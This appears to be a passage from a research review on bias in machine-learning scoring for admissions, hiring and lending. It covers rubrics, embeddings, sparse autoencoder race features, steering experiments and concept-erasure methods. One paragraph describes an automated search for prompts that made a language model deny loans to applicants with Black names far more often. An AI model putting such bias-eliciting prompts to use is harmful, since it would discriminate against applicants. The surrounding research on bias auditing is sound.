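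For the text embeddings, the change in π averaged 0.91. With b = 1, the model therefore adds 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 points of bias in favor of men, nearly all of the 2-point gap in the labels. The researchers' measurements matched the formula almost perfectly across all values of b.

The AUC for gender does not determine how much bias a model inherits. The researchers repeated the study with a second embedding model, from which they could predict gender with an AUC of 98.2%, almost as high as before. But the change in π averaged only 0.67, so the added bias at b = 1 would be 1.34 points instead of 1.82. AUC measures how well the features separate real men from real women, who differ in many ways, whereas the formula depends on how far the prediction moves when only the explicit signals change.

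### Bias from missing information

When trained on the original scores, with no bias added, the text embedding model favored the female version of an application by 0.67 points, a baseline bias of −0.67. With b = 1, the total bias is therefore 1.82 − 0.67 = 1.15 points. At b = 0.37 the two terms cancel, and the audit would find no bias even though the labels favor men by about 0.7 points.

Proposition 3 offers an explanation for the baseline. For a linear model with features R and label Y, it gives the bias as

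bias_T(h) = sᵀ Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y)

The vector s contains the average change in each feature when an application goes from female to male. The rest of the expression is the weights the linear model learns. A model is therefore biased when the features that change with gender also help predict the label. This can happen even when the labels are fair, if the features leave out something that matters and differs between men and women.

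Suppose that officers give 2 points for public service, which 60% of women and 30% of men have done, and that applicants are otherwise alike. If a model's features include pronouns but not public service, its best prediction adds 1.2 points for women and 0.6 for men. Changing "she" to "he" then lowers the predicted score by 0.6 points, although no officer considered gender. If the features also recorded public service, the weight on pronouns would fall to zero.

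The researchers found evidence for this explanation when they trained a model on the embeddings and the rubric together. Gender was still easy to predict from these features, but the baseline bias almost disappeared. If the officers had been favoring women directly, this model could have learned to do the same. Gender was apparently a proxy for information that the rubric contained and the embeddings did not capture well. Keeping only 250 numbers per document type may have contributed to this loss of information.

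Isley and colleagues use the same proposition to reinterpret a well-known failure. Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that Amazon had trained models on resumes it had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models gave lower scores to resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They favored verbs more common on male engineers' resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team working on them by early 2017.

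The usual explanation for the negative weight on the word "women's" is that Amazon's past hiring was biased and the models copied it. But the weight could also have arisen because the models lacked some job-relevant information that differed between male and female applicants. People familiar with the project told Dastin that the models had other problems too, and often recommended unqualified candidates. Nobody has published the data that would show which explanation is right. The difference matters because biased labels call for better labels or fewer features, while missing information calls for more features.

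### The rubric and three other remedies

Isley and colleagues compare the rubric with three common ways to remove gender from a model. Orthogonalization changes the features to make them statistically independent of gender. Redaction removes names, pronouns and other explicit signals of gender from the input text. Marginalization leaves the text and the model unchanged, but scores both the male and the female version of each application and uses a weighted average of their scores.

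The table shows how each method performed when the program admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. The researchers did not test orthogonalization, so its row gives only what follows from theory.

| Method | Bias between male and female versions | Women in the admitted class | Quality of the admitted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings, no remedy | Rises steadily with b | Almost none at b = 2.5 | Falls as b rises |
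| Orthogonalization | Zero if gender is fully removed | Same share as among applicants | Suffers if one group is stronger |
| Redaction | Zero by design | Fewer than with the rubric | Lower than with the rubric |
| Marginalization | Zero by design | Substantially fewer than with the rubric | Lower than with the rubric |
| Rubric | Close to zero when measured | Most balanced of the methods tested | Highest of the methods tested |

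If the features are independent of gender, any decision based on them is too. Orthogonalization therefore makes women's share of the admitted class equal to their share of the applicants. If women make up half of applicants but 60% of the strongest fifth, some of those women lose their places to weaker men.

Redaction has no bias by the researchers' measure, because it makes the male and female versions of an application identical. But a model could still predict gender from embeddings of the redacted text, with an AUC of about 81%, by using subtler patterns that the redaction had left in place. A scoring model trained on biased labels can use those patterns to give lower scores to people who resemble the women in its training data.

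For a rough estimate, suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and each group's scores on the gender prediction are normally distributed with the same variance. At redaction's AUC of 81%, the average π is then about 0.3 higher for men than for women. With b = 1, men's predicted scores would be inflated by about 0.6 points relative to women's. At the rubric's AUC of 62%, the difference in π is about 0.04 and the inflation is less than 0.1 points. Both methods show almost no bias between the two versions of an application, but redaction passes on several times as much of the bias in the labels.

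Marginalization failed for a different reason. With fair labels, the text embedding model gives women slightly higher scores, which apparently compensates for missing information about them. Averaging the male and female scores removes this adjustment without supplying the missing information, so women receive lower scores than their qualifications justify.

The rubric model was also the most accurate at predicting the original scores. But the models that used embeddings had smaller errors on the biased labels, because they could predict both the applicants' quality and the added bias. A developer who has only the biased labels and chooses the model that predicts them best would therefore tend to choose the more biased one.

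This comparison favors the rubric because the researchers based it on the officers' original scoring guide and revised it to match the officers' judgments, so it should predict their scores well. Few employers or lenders have criteria that describe their past decisions so completely. In a second test, Isley and colleagues replaced the officers' scores with the first-year grades in core quantitative courses of students who had enrolled in 2024, and again added a bias in favor of men. The rubric models selected students with higher actual grades than the embedding models did, and the share of women changed much less as the bias grew. This is better evidence that the method works beyond the officers' own scores, although it covers only admitted students.

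The rubric models used 811 features, including some structured data and markers for missing values. When the researchers trained models on random subsets of these features, bias stayed near zero even with 81 features, but the admitted class was weaker. A short list of criteria can therefore pass the audit because none of them changes with a name or pronoun, even if the list omits much of what makes a good student.

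### Bias in the weight of a legitimate criterion

In these tests, the researchers added the bias directly to men's and women's scores. In another test, they raised the scores of applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering and lowered everyone else's. Applicants with those majors were disproportionately men, so the change favored men indirectly.

The rubric model again showed almost no bias between the male and female versions of an application. It also selected more women than the text embedding model. But the quality of its admitted class, measured by the original scores, fell as the advantage grew, and eventually dropped below that of the embedding model's class.

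The rubric could not prevent this because an applicant's major is one of its items. The labels overweighted the three majors, and the model learned to do the same. Changing a sociology graduate's name from Anna to Adam does not change the degree, so comparing the two versions does not reveal the distortion. The researchers had also exempted the three majors from the usual penalty on large weights, which may have let the rubric model learn the distortion more fully. The test therefore shows how badly the method can fail, but may overstate how badly it usually does.

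A rubric therefore protects against label bias only to the extent that the bias depends on something outside the rubric. Isley and colleagues give the example of officers who undervalue public service, which women may be more likely to have done. A model trained on those officers' scores would also undervalue it and so penalize qualified women through a criterion that everyone accepts.

The rubric does make this kind of bias easier to find. In a linear model, an admissions officer can look up the weight on an engineering degree and ask whether it is reasonable. The text embeddings have no such weight. But to judge the weight, the officer needs an idea of what an engineering degree should be worth that doesn't come from the biased labels.

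### Features that a reader can check

Most of the rubric's items are facts that anyone with the application can check. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to grading short exam answers in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, where they build and test a system called AnalyticScore. They argue that features should be "explicitly identifiable elements of student work", not characteristics that a model infers about the student.

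One example question asks how pandas and koalas are similar and how both differ from pythons. AnalyticScore works in three steps:

1. A language model reads students' answers, without their grades, and lists up to 15 statements that occur in them.
2. A language model labels each answer 2 if it contains a direct paraphrase of a given statement, 1 if it contains a partial paraphrase and 0 if it contains neither.
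3. A simple model, trained on human grades, adds up a weight for each label and compares the total with a set of thresholds to determine the grade.

If a teacher thinks the system missed a statement, they can correct the label and recalculate the grade by hand. The labels are also whole numbers, with no decimals that could carry extra information.

Kim and colleagues tested AnalyticScore on US schoolchildren's answers to ten questions. They measured agreement with human grades using a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and gives large disagreements more weight. AnalyticScore averaged 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the best opaque model and 0.88 for a second human grader. Using readable features therefore reduced accuracy somewhat in this test, whereas the admissions rubric predicted the original scores better than the embeddings did.

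The researchers also had seven people label a sample of answers. On the same scale, the labels from a small, fine-tuned language model agreed with the majority of these people at about 0.90 in science, 0.72 for informational texts and 0.81 for literature. But the model was poor at recognizing partial paraphrases, with F1 scores of only 0.17 to 0.26 for that label. If it missed correct ideas more often in answers by students still learning English, its labels would carry information about the students' backgrounds that is not in the actual content of their answers. A teacher could find such an error by comparing the label with the answer. Kim and colleagues did not test for protected attributes, and they warn that an interpretable system is not automatically fair.

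A feature with an accurate name can still pick up information about something else. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) tested this on 200 artificial cover letters. They built known traits into the letters, such as years of experience and the prestige of the applicant's school, and kept the traits nearly unrelated to one another. A powerful language model then read all the letters and proposed 21 features, and a cheaper model scored each letter on them.

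Only 13 of the 21 features tracked exactly one trait. Those features still had an average correlation of 0.109 with traits they were not supposed to measure. The researchers' own method, which combines many comparisons between pairs of letters, increased the number to 16 of 21 and lowered the correlation to 0.090. Some of this correlation is noise, since two unrelated traits in 200 letters typically correlate by about 0.06 in either direction. The traits did not include race or gender, but an auditor could use the same design to test for them.

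### Traits inferred from voice and face

Some earlier hiring systems relied on features that are much harder to check. In 2018, Dastin reported that HireVue was analyzing candidates' speech and facial expressions in video interviews for clients such as Unilever and Hilton. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) notes that such videos contain a lot of information about gender, race, age and disability.

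In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) measured how much of this information the features contain. They recorded mock interviews with 733 people, mostly college students, and trained raters judged how hireable each person was. Software then computed thousands of features from the words people used, about 125 from their voices, and about 250 from their faces and movements. The voice features included loudness and small irregularities in the sound, and the face features included estimates of individual muscle movements.

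The researchers selected 262 men and 262 women with similar ratings. They trained models to predict the ratings from each set of features, then simulated hiring the top 10%. The last column of the table gives the disparate impact ratio of those selections.

| Features | AUC for predicting gender | Correlation with human ratings | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
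| Face and movement | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| All together | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

Adding voice and face features to the words barely improved the accuracy of the predictions and made selection less equal. The table also illustrates the difference between carrying information about gender and using it. Voice features revealed gender almost perfectly, but selection based on them was as balanced as selection based on words. Face features revealed less about gender but led to the largest disparity.

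Booth and colleagues then repeatedly removed the ten features that best predicted gender until a model could no longer predict it better than chance. About two thirds of the word features remained, but only 8 of the voice features and none of the face features. With the remaining features combined, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.38, and the impact ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.87.

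They also tried standardizing each feature separately for men and women, so that both groups had the same average. This reduced the AUC for voices to 0.69 and for faces to 0.58, but raised it for words from 0.73 to 0.99. The likely reason is that most people never use most words. Before the adjustment, everyone who did not use a word had the value zero. Afterwards, because the groups had started with different averages, the men who did not use it all had one value and the women all had another, which revealed their gender.

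*Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) reports a companion study of 511 students in which models predicted personality traits as well as hireability. The researchers did not give the models the students' gender, but note that pitch and other voice features often encode it. For hireability, selecting the top 10% by human ratings gave an impact ratio of 1.0, while selecting by the model's predictions gave 0.70. For extraversion, the ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Women's average extraversion was 0.09 standard deviations above men's in the human ratings and 0.49 above in the predictions. Part of that increase may be because the predictions varied less than the ratings, which makes the same gap larger when measured in standard deviations.

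People understand both "extraversion" and "grade in calculus," but an applicant can use a transcript to dispute only the grade. An auditor can also use the transcript to separate excess leakage from proxy correlation. For extraversion, the video study's only standard was the opinion of people who had watched the same recordings. If gender affected their judgments, the auditor would be comparing one biased measure with another.

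Many features lie between these extremes. The admissions rubric includes the strength of a recommender's endorsement, which someone can check by rereading the letter, although two readers may disagree. Rereading only shows whether the rating matches the letter. If recommenders write more warmly about men than about equally qualified women, an accurate rating will carry that bias into the score.

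## Do named features inside language models separate race and gender from everything else?

People can read the admissions rubric because they chose its criteria before a language model filled in the values. Researchers have also looked for readable features among the numbers a language model already computes. If one of those features stood for race and the others carried no information about it, an auditor could watch that feature to see whether a score depended on race, or switch it off.

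### Features that start without names

Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a list of numbers, often thousands long. A single number may respond to several unrelated concepts, so a person learns little from reading the numbers one by one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain this design by noting that a large body of text covers a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few.

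The autoencoder's encoder turns the model's numbers x into features z, and its decoder turns the features back into an approximation x̂. One version minimizes

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how far the approximation is from the original, and the second adds up the sizes of the features. A larger λ makes more features zero. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, the autoencoder receives no list of concepts. No term in the formula favors separating race from whatever often accompanies it in the training text, and one feature that covers both may give a lower total than two separate features.

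Researchers usually name a feature by showing a language model some passages that activate the feature strongly and some that don't, and asking what the first group has in common. They then check how well the name predicts where the feature is active in other passages.

### What a name leaves out

A name that passes this check may fit other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 features that human experts had labeled in two small language models. The experts used only 235 labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They labeled 101 features "plural nouns". They also wrote notes on 70 features, and more than half of the notes contained words such as "mostly" or "sometimes", which suggests that the labels were incomplete.

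A feature can also stay inactive on text that fits its name. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a feature, then counted how many activated it. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on the naming check, 82 (about 6%) activated on half of the new passages or fewer. People compared a sample of the passages that didn't activate the feature with the originals and rated 79% of them indistinguishable. A feature named "mentions of race" might therefore not activate on some passages that mention race.

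A feature's name describes the text that activates it, which may not match what the feature does to the output. Every autoencoder feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the model's own internal list. Researchers test a feature's effect by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's numbers, or subtracting it, and observing how the output changes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a test of a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Going from subtracting the feature to adding it raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but it also raised the age bias score by 13%.

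### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for race features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, using autoencoders with about 16,000 features. They took hospital discharge summaries of patients who had reported their race as Black or White and recorded each feature's highest value in each summary. They trained a simple model to predict race from these values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both sizes of Gemma, the most predictive feature responded to the term "African-American". That feature alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

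Besides that term, the feature responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police. Some existing feature names were wrong for medical text (one feature labeled as being about vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements), so the researchers renamed the features using clinical notes.

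Both models were then asked whether each of 500 hospital patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the "African-American" feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger, while steering with "white" features changed it by −1 and 9 points. The prompt required each answer to begin with the patient's race. Most answers steered with the "African-American" feature said the patient was Black, but none of the reasons that followed mentioned race.

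The experiment shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much a patient's race ordinarily affects it. The researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. Ahsan and Wallace also describe steering as changing only the patient's race, which is doubtful because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and the police, and those associations could raise the predicted risk directly. The comparison with white patients is also inexact, because the "white" features came from later layers than the "African-American" ones. In the earlier layers, the "white" features responded to any use of the word, including "white blood cell".

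### Switching the features off

Ahsan and Wallace also tested whether setting the feature to zero would reduce bias. They first asked the models to invent patients with various conditions, 500 times per condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No change | Prompt warning against stereotypes | Feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
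| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching features off did much less when the models had to judge detailed cases. The researchers wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. In two other tests, one for each model, they asked whether a patient should receive pain medication. Changing the patient's race shifted the odds of a "yes" in all five tests. The largest gap was for fibroids, where the odds were about 1.7 times as high for Black patients as for white patients.

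This time the researchers set every race-related feature they could find to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The gap shrank by about a tenth for fibroids and a sixth for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and did not change in the other three tests. Switching off race features in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but in the cocaine test it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a few features contain most of the information about race in the simple task, while in realistic cases it is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts, so removing it would also remove medical information.

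Named features work better when particular words express the protected attribute. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a blog post, reexamines a classifier trained to tell nurses from professors using biographies in which gender matched profession perfectly. The classifier was only 63% accurate on biographies where the two were unrelated. Setting 55 gender-related features to zero raised its accuracy to 88.5%. Setting just ten features to zero, all from the very start of the model, where features respond to individual words, raised it to 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training text gave 86.5% without an autoencoder.

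### Matched mortgage applications

Names can suggest race without stating it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and had the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model approve or deny each application. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black people and the other a name associated with White people.

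The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. In 22 pairs it made different decisions for the two names, favoring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, a difference that chance easily explains. Its confidence was also about the same for both groups.

The researchers then compared the model's internal numbers at the point where it gives its decision. For each pair, they subtracted the numbers for the White name from those for the Black name, and they averaged the results to get one direction, μ, for each layer. Its length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. To steer, they added a multiple of this direction to an application's numbers h, or subtracted it:

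h̃ = h ± αμ

Adding the direction with α = 40 in the middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approved applications with White names into denials. Subtracting it rarely turned denials of applications with Black names into approvals. This asymmetry depends on the model. In Qwen2.5, steering mostly changed decisions on applications with Black names, and in Llama 3.1 it made the output incoherent.

At α = 1, steering adds the average change that a different name makes. At α = 40, it adds 40 times as much, which is about 40% of the size of the internal numbers. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can change decisions, but not that it normally does. Directions built from pairs of White names or pairs of Black names flipped far fewer decisions. These directions were also much shorter, so they changed the internal numbers less at the same α, which may explain part of the difference.

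Prompts could also bring out the hidden information. A second language model searched for instructions that didn't mention race but would make Gemma 3 treat the two groups differently. Gemma 3 approved 37.6% of applications with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names under the most effective instruction. Part of this bias came from the instruction, which told the model to consider applicants' names. The best instructions from three other searches produced gaps of 2 to 22 percentage points.

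### A search that found no race feature

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for the same information with autoencoders at four of the model's 48 layers. They estimated how much each feature's value differed between applications with Black and White names, after accounting for the financial details and the county. The features with the largest differences had no apparent connection to race.

They offer two explanations. The information may be spread across many features, each of which changes only a little. Steering would still detect it, because it adds all the small changes at once. Or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to have a feature for race.

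The autoencoder's size alone is a doubtful explanation, since Ahsan and Wallace found race features with autoencoders of the same size, although they used smaller models and notes that sometimes stated race outright. A larger autoencoder might not solve the problem, because Tian and colleagues found that features in wider autoencoders responded less reliably, on average, to text that should activate them.

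Another possibility is that the search found information about race in features whose labels don't indicate it. Only the applicant's name differed within each pair, so any feature whose value consistently differs between the groups carries information about race, whatever its label. Some of the top-ranked differences may be due to chance, which an auditor could check using new pairs with new names.

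In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied a direction with an innocuous name, "expertise". They built it by subtracting a model's average internal numbers for sentences by self-described beginners from those for sentences by self-described experts. They then asked the models work-related questions, adding a line about the user's race, gender or income. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, users who said they were White or Black received higher expertise scores than Hispanic or Asian users. In the larger one, scores were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. When the smaller model judged resumes, adding the direction raised its hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. Without either change, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups.

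### Detectors for a known attribute

An auditor who already knows which attribute to look for can train a detector for it. *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) compares three kinds of detector. A concept vector is a direction that a linear classifier learns from labeled texts. A concept bottleneck model learns the attribute together with another task. A bias subspace comes from the average embeddings of words for each group, so it needs no labeled texts. The table shows F1 scores for the first two, both on the dataset used to train them and on others.

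| Texts | Concept vector, same dataset | Concept vector, other dataset | Bottleneck, same dataset | Bottleneck, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (gender) | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Online comments (several attributes) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Tweets (African-American or "white" English) | not tested | 0.08 | not tested | 0.005 |

One cause of failure is that the detectors had learned from texts that mention race, but the tweets reveal it through dialect. A detector for the topic of race may be useless for checking whether a model can infer an applicant's race from how a cover letter is written. Bias subspaces do not depend on a training dataset, but their values correlated slightly less with the true labels overall. Across the three methods, correlations were weaker for race and disability than for gender and religion.

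### What an auditor can conclude

A model can encode race even if none of its features is named "race." The information may be spread over many features, captured by a feature with another name, or lost in the autoencoder's approximation of the model's internal activations. An auditor can avoid the last problem by running a reconstruction test directly on the activations. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation of 113 classification tasks in which classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than those trained on activations. They recommend autoencoders mainly for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as the link between Black patients and incarceration.

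How much a hidden attribute matters also depends on which part of the model the scoring system uses. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that several models represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female internally but often answered "male" when forced to choose. A lender that uses only a language model's final answer can test that answer with matched applications. If the lender feeds the language model's internal numbers into its own scoring model, balanced answers offer no protection, because the scoring model can learn to use any information about the attribute in those numbers.

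## Can the protected information be removed from the features?

A developer whose features reveal a protected attribute can try to remove that information. Methods range from deleting a column to training a network that rewrites all the features, and each protects against a different set of predictors.

### Dropping a feature

Deleting a proxy usually lowers accuracy, because the same feature may also help predict the outcome. In the California census data where Sharma flagged education as a proxy for "some other race alone", a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Its AUC was 0.896 with education and 0.887 without it.

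Deleting the features that encode a protected attribute also doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, because the remaining features may encode it too. This apparently happened when the MIT researchers removed gendered concepts from their image model.

### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, which the MIT researchers also tried, the network that computes the features, called the encoder, minimizes

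L(task) − λ L(adversary)

so it gains by making the adversary worse at predicting the protected attribute. When the adversary does no better than chance, the attribute appears to be gone.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that protected information can remain in features even when it appears to have been removed. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either the sentiment of a deleted emoji or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age group, each balanced so that chance accuracy was 50%. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets.

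| Task and attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The figure for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never seen. Using five adversaries at once lowered it to 54.8% on the original tweets, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the task. No variant removed the information completely in every setting.

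A likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current state at each step. A classifier trained after the encoder is fixed can learn patterns that the adversary never converged on. Rare words also contributed, probably because they appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to correct for them. The race labels came from an algorithm that used the tweets' wording, so race was unusually easy to predict from this text. Even so, auditors of any scoring system should test the finished features with a new classifier and disregard the adversary's score.

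### Linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method, least-squares concept erasure, that needs no adversary and comes with a proof. It changes the features X so that their averages are the same in every group a of the protected attribute A:

E[X | A = a] = E[X]

The LEACE paper proves that every feature has zero covariance with group membership exactly when no linear predictor of the group can achieve a lower average loss, for any convex loss, than one that gives everyone the same output. LEACE rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the directions that correlate with the group (at most one when there are two groups), and reverses the rescaling. It changes the features less than any other linear transformation that achieves zero covariance.

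Equal averages can hide a great deal. Suppose a lender has two yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0, for 100 women and 100 men.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 |

Both features average 0.5 for women and for men, so LEACE changes nothing. A logistic regression trained to predict sex would give everyone a probability of 50%. But the two features are always equal for women and always different for men, so the nonlinear formula (x₁ − x₂)² equals 0 for every woman and 1 for every man.

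The guarantee does not ensure equal decisions even from a linear score with a cutoff. If the lender adds up the two features and approves only applicants who score 2, it approves 50 women and no men. Women and men have the same average score, as the proof requires, but women's scores are more spread out, so only women reach the cutoff.

Real embeddings behave similarly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' embeddings of celebrity photographs. They used 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair to predict and the other to hide. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the hidden attribute with an average AUC of only 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, but small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

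Linear erasure can also make linear models, which people find easiest to interpret, much less accurate. Using chest X-rays, He, Li and colleagues erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment and is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. The AUC of a linear model for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still predict who had a tube, with an AUC of 0.771. A lender's linear scorecard could likewise lose much of its accuracy while a nonlinear model could still predict the protected attribute.

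### Nonlinear erasure

Stronger methods try to make the groups' whole distributions match. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) did this with a language model's embeddings of about 400,000 biographies by keeping only the dimensions in which men and women looked alike. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time for these biographies.

| Embeddings | Gender predicted correctly | Occupation predicted correctly |
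|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Such figures depend on the attacker. Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested an earlier method, KRaM, and found that it left gender predictable about 3 points above chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried several nonlinear attackers on the same collection of biographies and reported the result from the most successful one. Every earlier method they tested, including KRaM, left gender predictable at least 8 points above chance. Differences in implementation may explain part of the gap.

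Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to close to chance. Occupation accuracy fell only mildly when the embeddings came from a more capable language model and occupation labels were available during erasure. They conclude that the loss in accuracy depends partly on how a model represents the data. A better representation can therefore reduce the loss, but cannot eliminate it if men and women in the data have different occupations.

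Failed attempts to recover an attribute cannot prove that it is gone, however many are made. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give a proof for an ideal case. An encoder turns the features X into a new representation Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and the protected attribute A. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, then Z retains as much information about X as any representation independent of A could. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the same maximum, H(X | A), the uncertainty about the features that remains once the attribute is known.

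Training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that the rest of the data is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that if the useful content reveals the attribute, no method can preserve all of that content and completely erase the attribute. This is usually the case in lending, because employment, income and credit history differ between groups.

### Adjusting a feature instead of dropping it

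Sharma proposes a compromise for single features that fail the distributional proxy test. A model g, the adjuster, looks at a person's other features X_o, none of which is flagged as a proxy, and calculates a correction to the proxy x_p:

x_adj = x_p + g(X_o)

Training the adjuster minimizes

D(x_adj, A) + λ‖g(X_o)‖

D measures how strongly the most revealing region of the adjusted feature indicates group membership, and the second term penalizes large corrections. Training requires data on the protected attribute, but scoring new applicants does not.

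On artificial data, every feature that had failed the test passed it after adjustment. When the feature was a strong predictor of the outcome, adjusting it kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that removing it would have lost. The next table shows results for education in the California data, where the threshold is a share of 28% and the adjuster is a neural network.

| Version of education | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over removal |
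|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |

The adjuster works clearly better than adding noise. But its correction depends only on the other features, which the scoring model also receives, so anyone who knows g can calculate the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. Together, the features therefore contain exactly as much information about the group as before, and a flexible scoring model could learn to undo the adjustment. This may be one reason the model stays so accurate. Sharma leaves combinations of features to separate checks for unequal outcomes.

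The adjustment also changes what the feature means. Sharma uses length of credit history as an example, since a long history can reveal that an applicant is older. If a lender capped the value at ten years, it would still be a length of credit history, up to a stated limit. But a learned correction might subtract 4 years from one applicant's 12-year history and add 1 year to another's because their incomes and debts differ. The adjusted values, 8 and 13, would no longer be the length of either applicant's credit history.

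The adjusted value keeps some of the original meaning, because an extra year of history still adds a year to it if nothing else changes. But the difference between the two applicants' adjusted values comes entirely from their other features. If the lender rejected the first applicant for "length of credit history", that person's credit file would not support the reason. To explain the score accurately, the lender would have to disclose the correction and what it was based on.

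### When removal succeeds completely

Orthogonalization aims to make the features independent of group membership. If it succeeds, decisions based only on these features give all groups the same approval rate (demographic parity), even if the groups differ in relevant qualifications.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate the minimum cost in accuracy. If a share q of a group is qualified and the lender approves a share r of it, the lender must be wrong about at least |r − q| of the group. With the same r for both groups, the two error rates add up to at least the difference between their shares of qualified people:

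error₁ + error₂ ≥ |q₁ − q₂|

Suppose the lender from the earlier example wants to approve exactly the people with steady employment, 60 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men. Under demographic parity, its error rates for women and men must add up to at least 20 percentage points. For instance, it could approve 70 of each by accepting 10 women without steady jobs and rejecting 10 men who have them.

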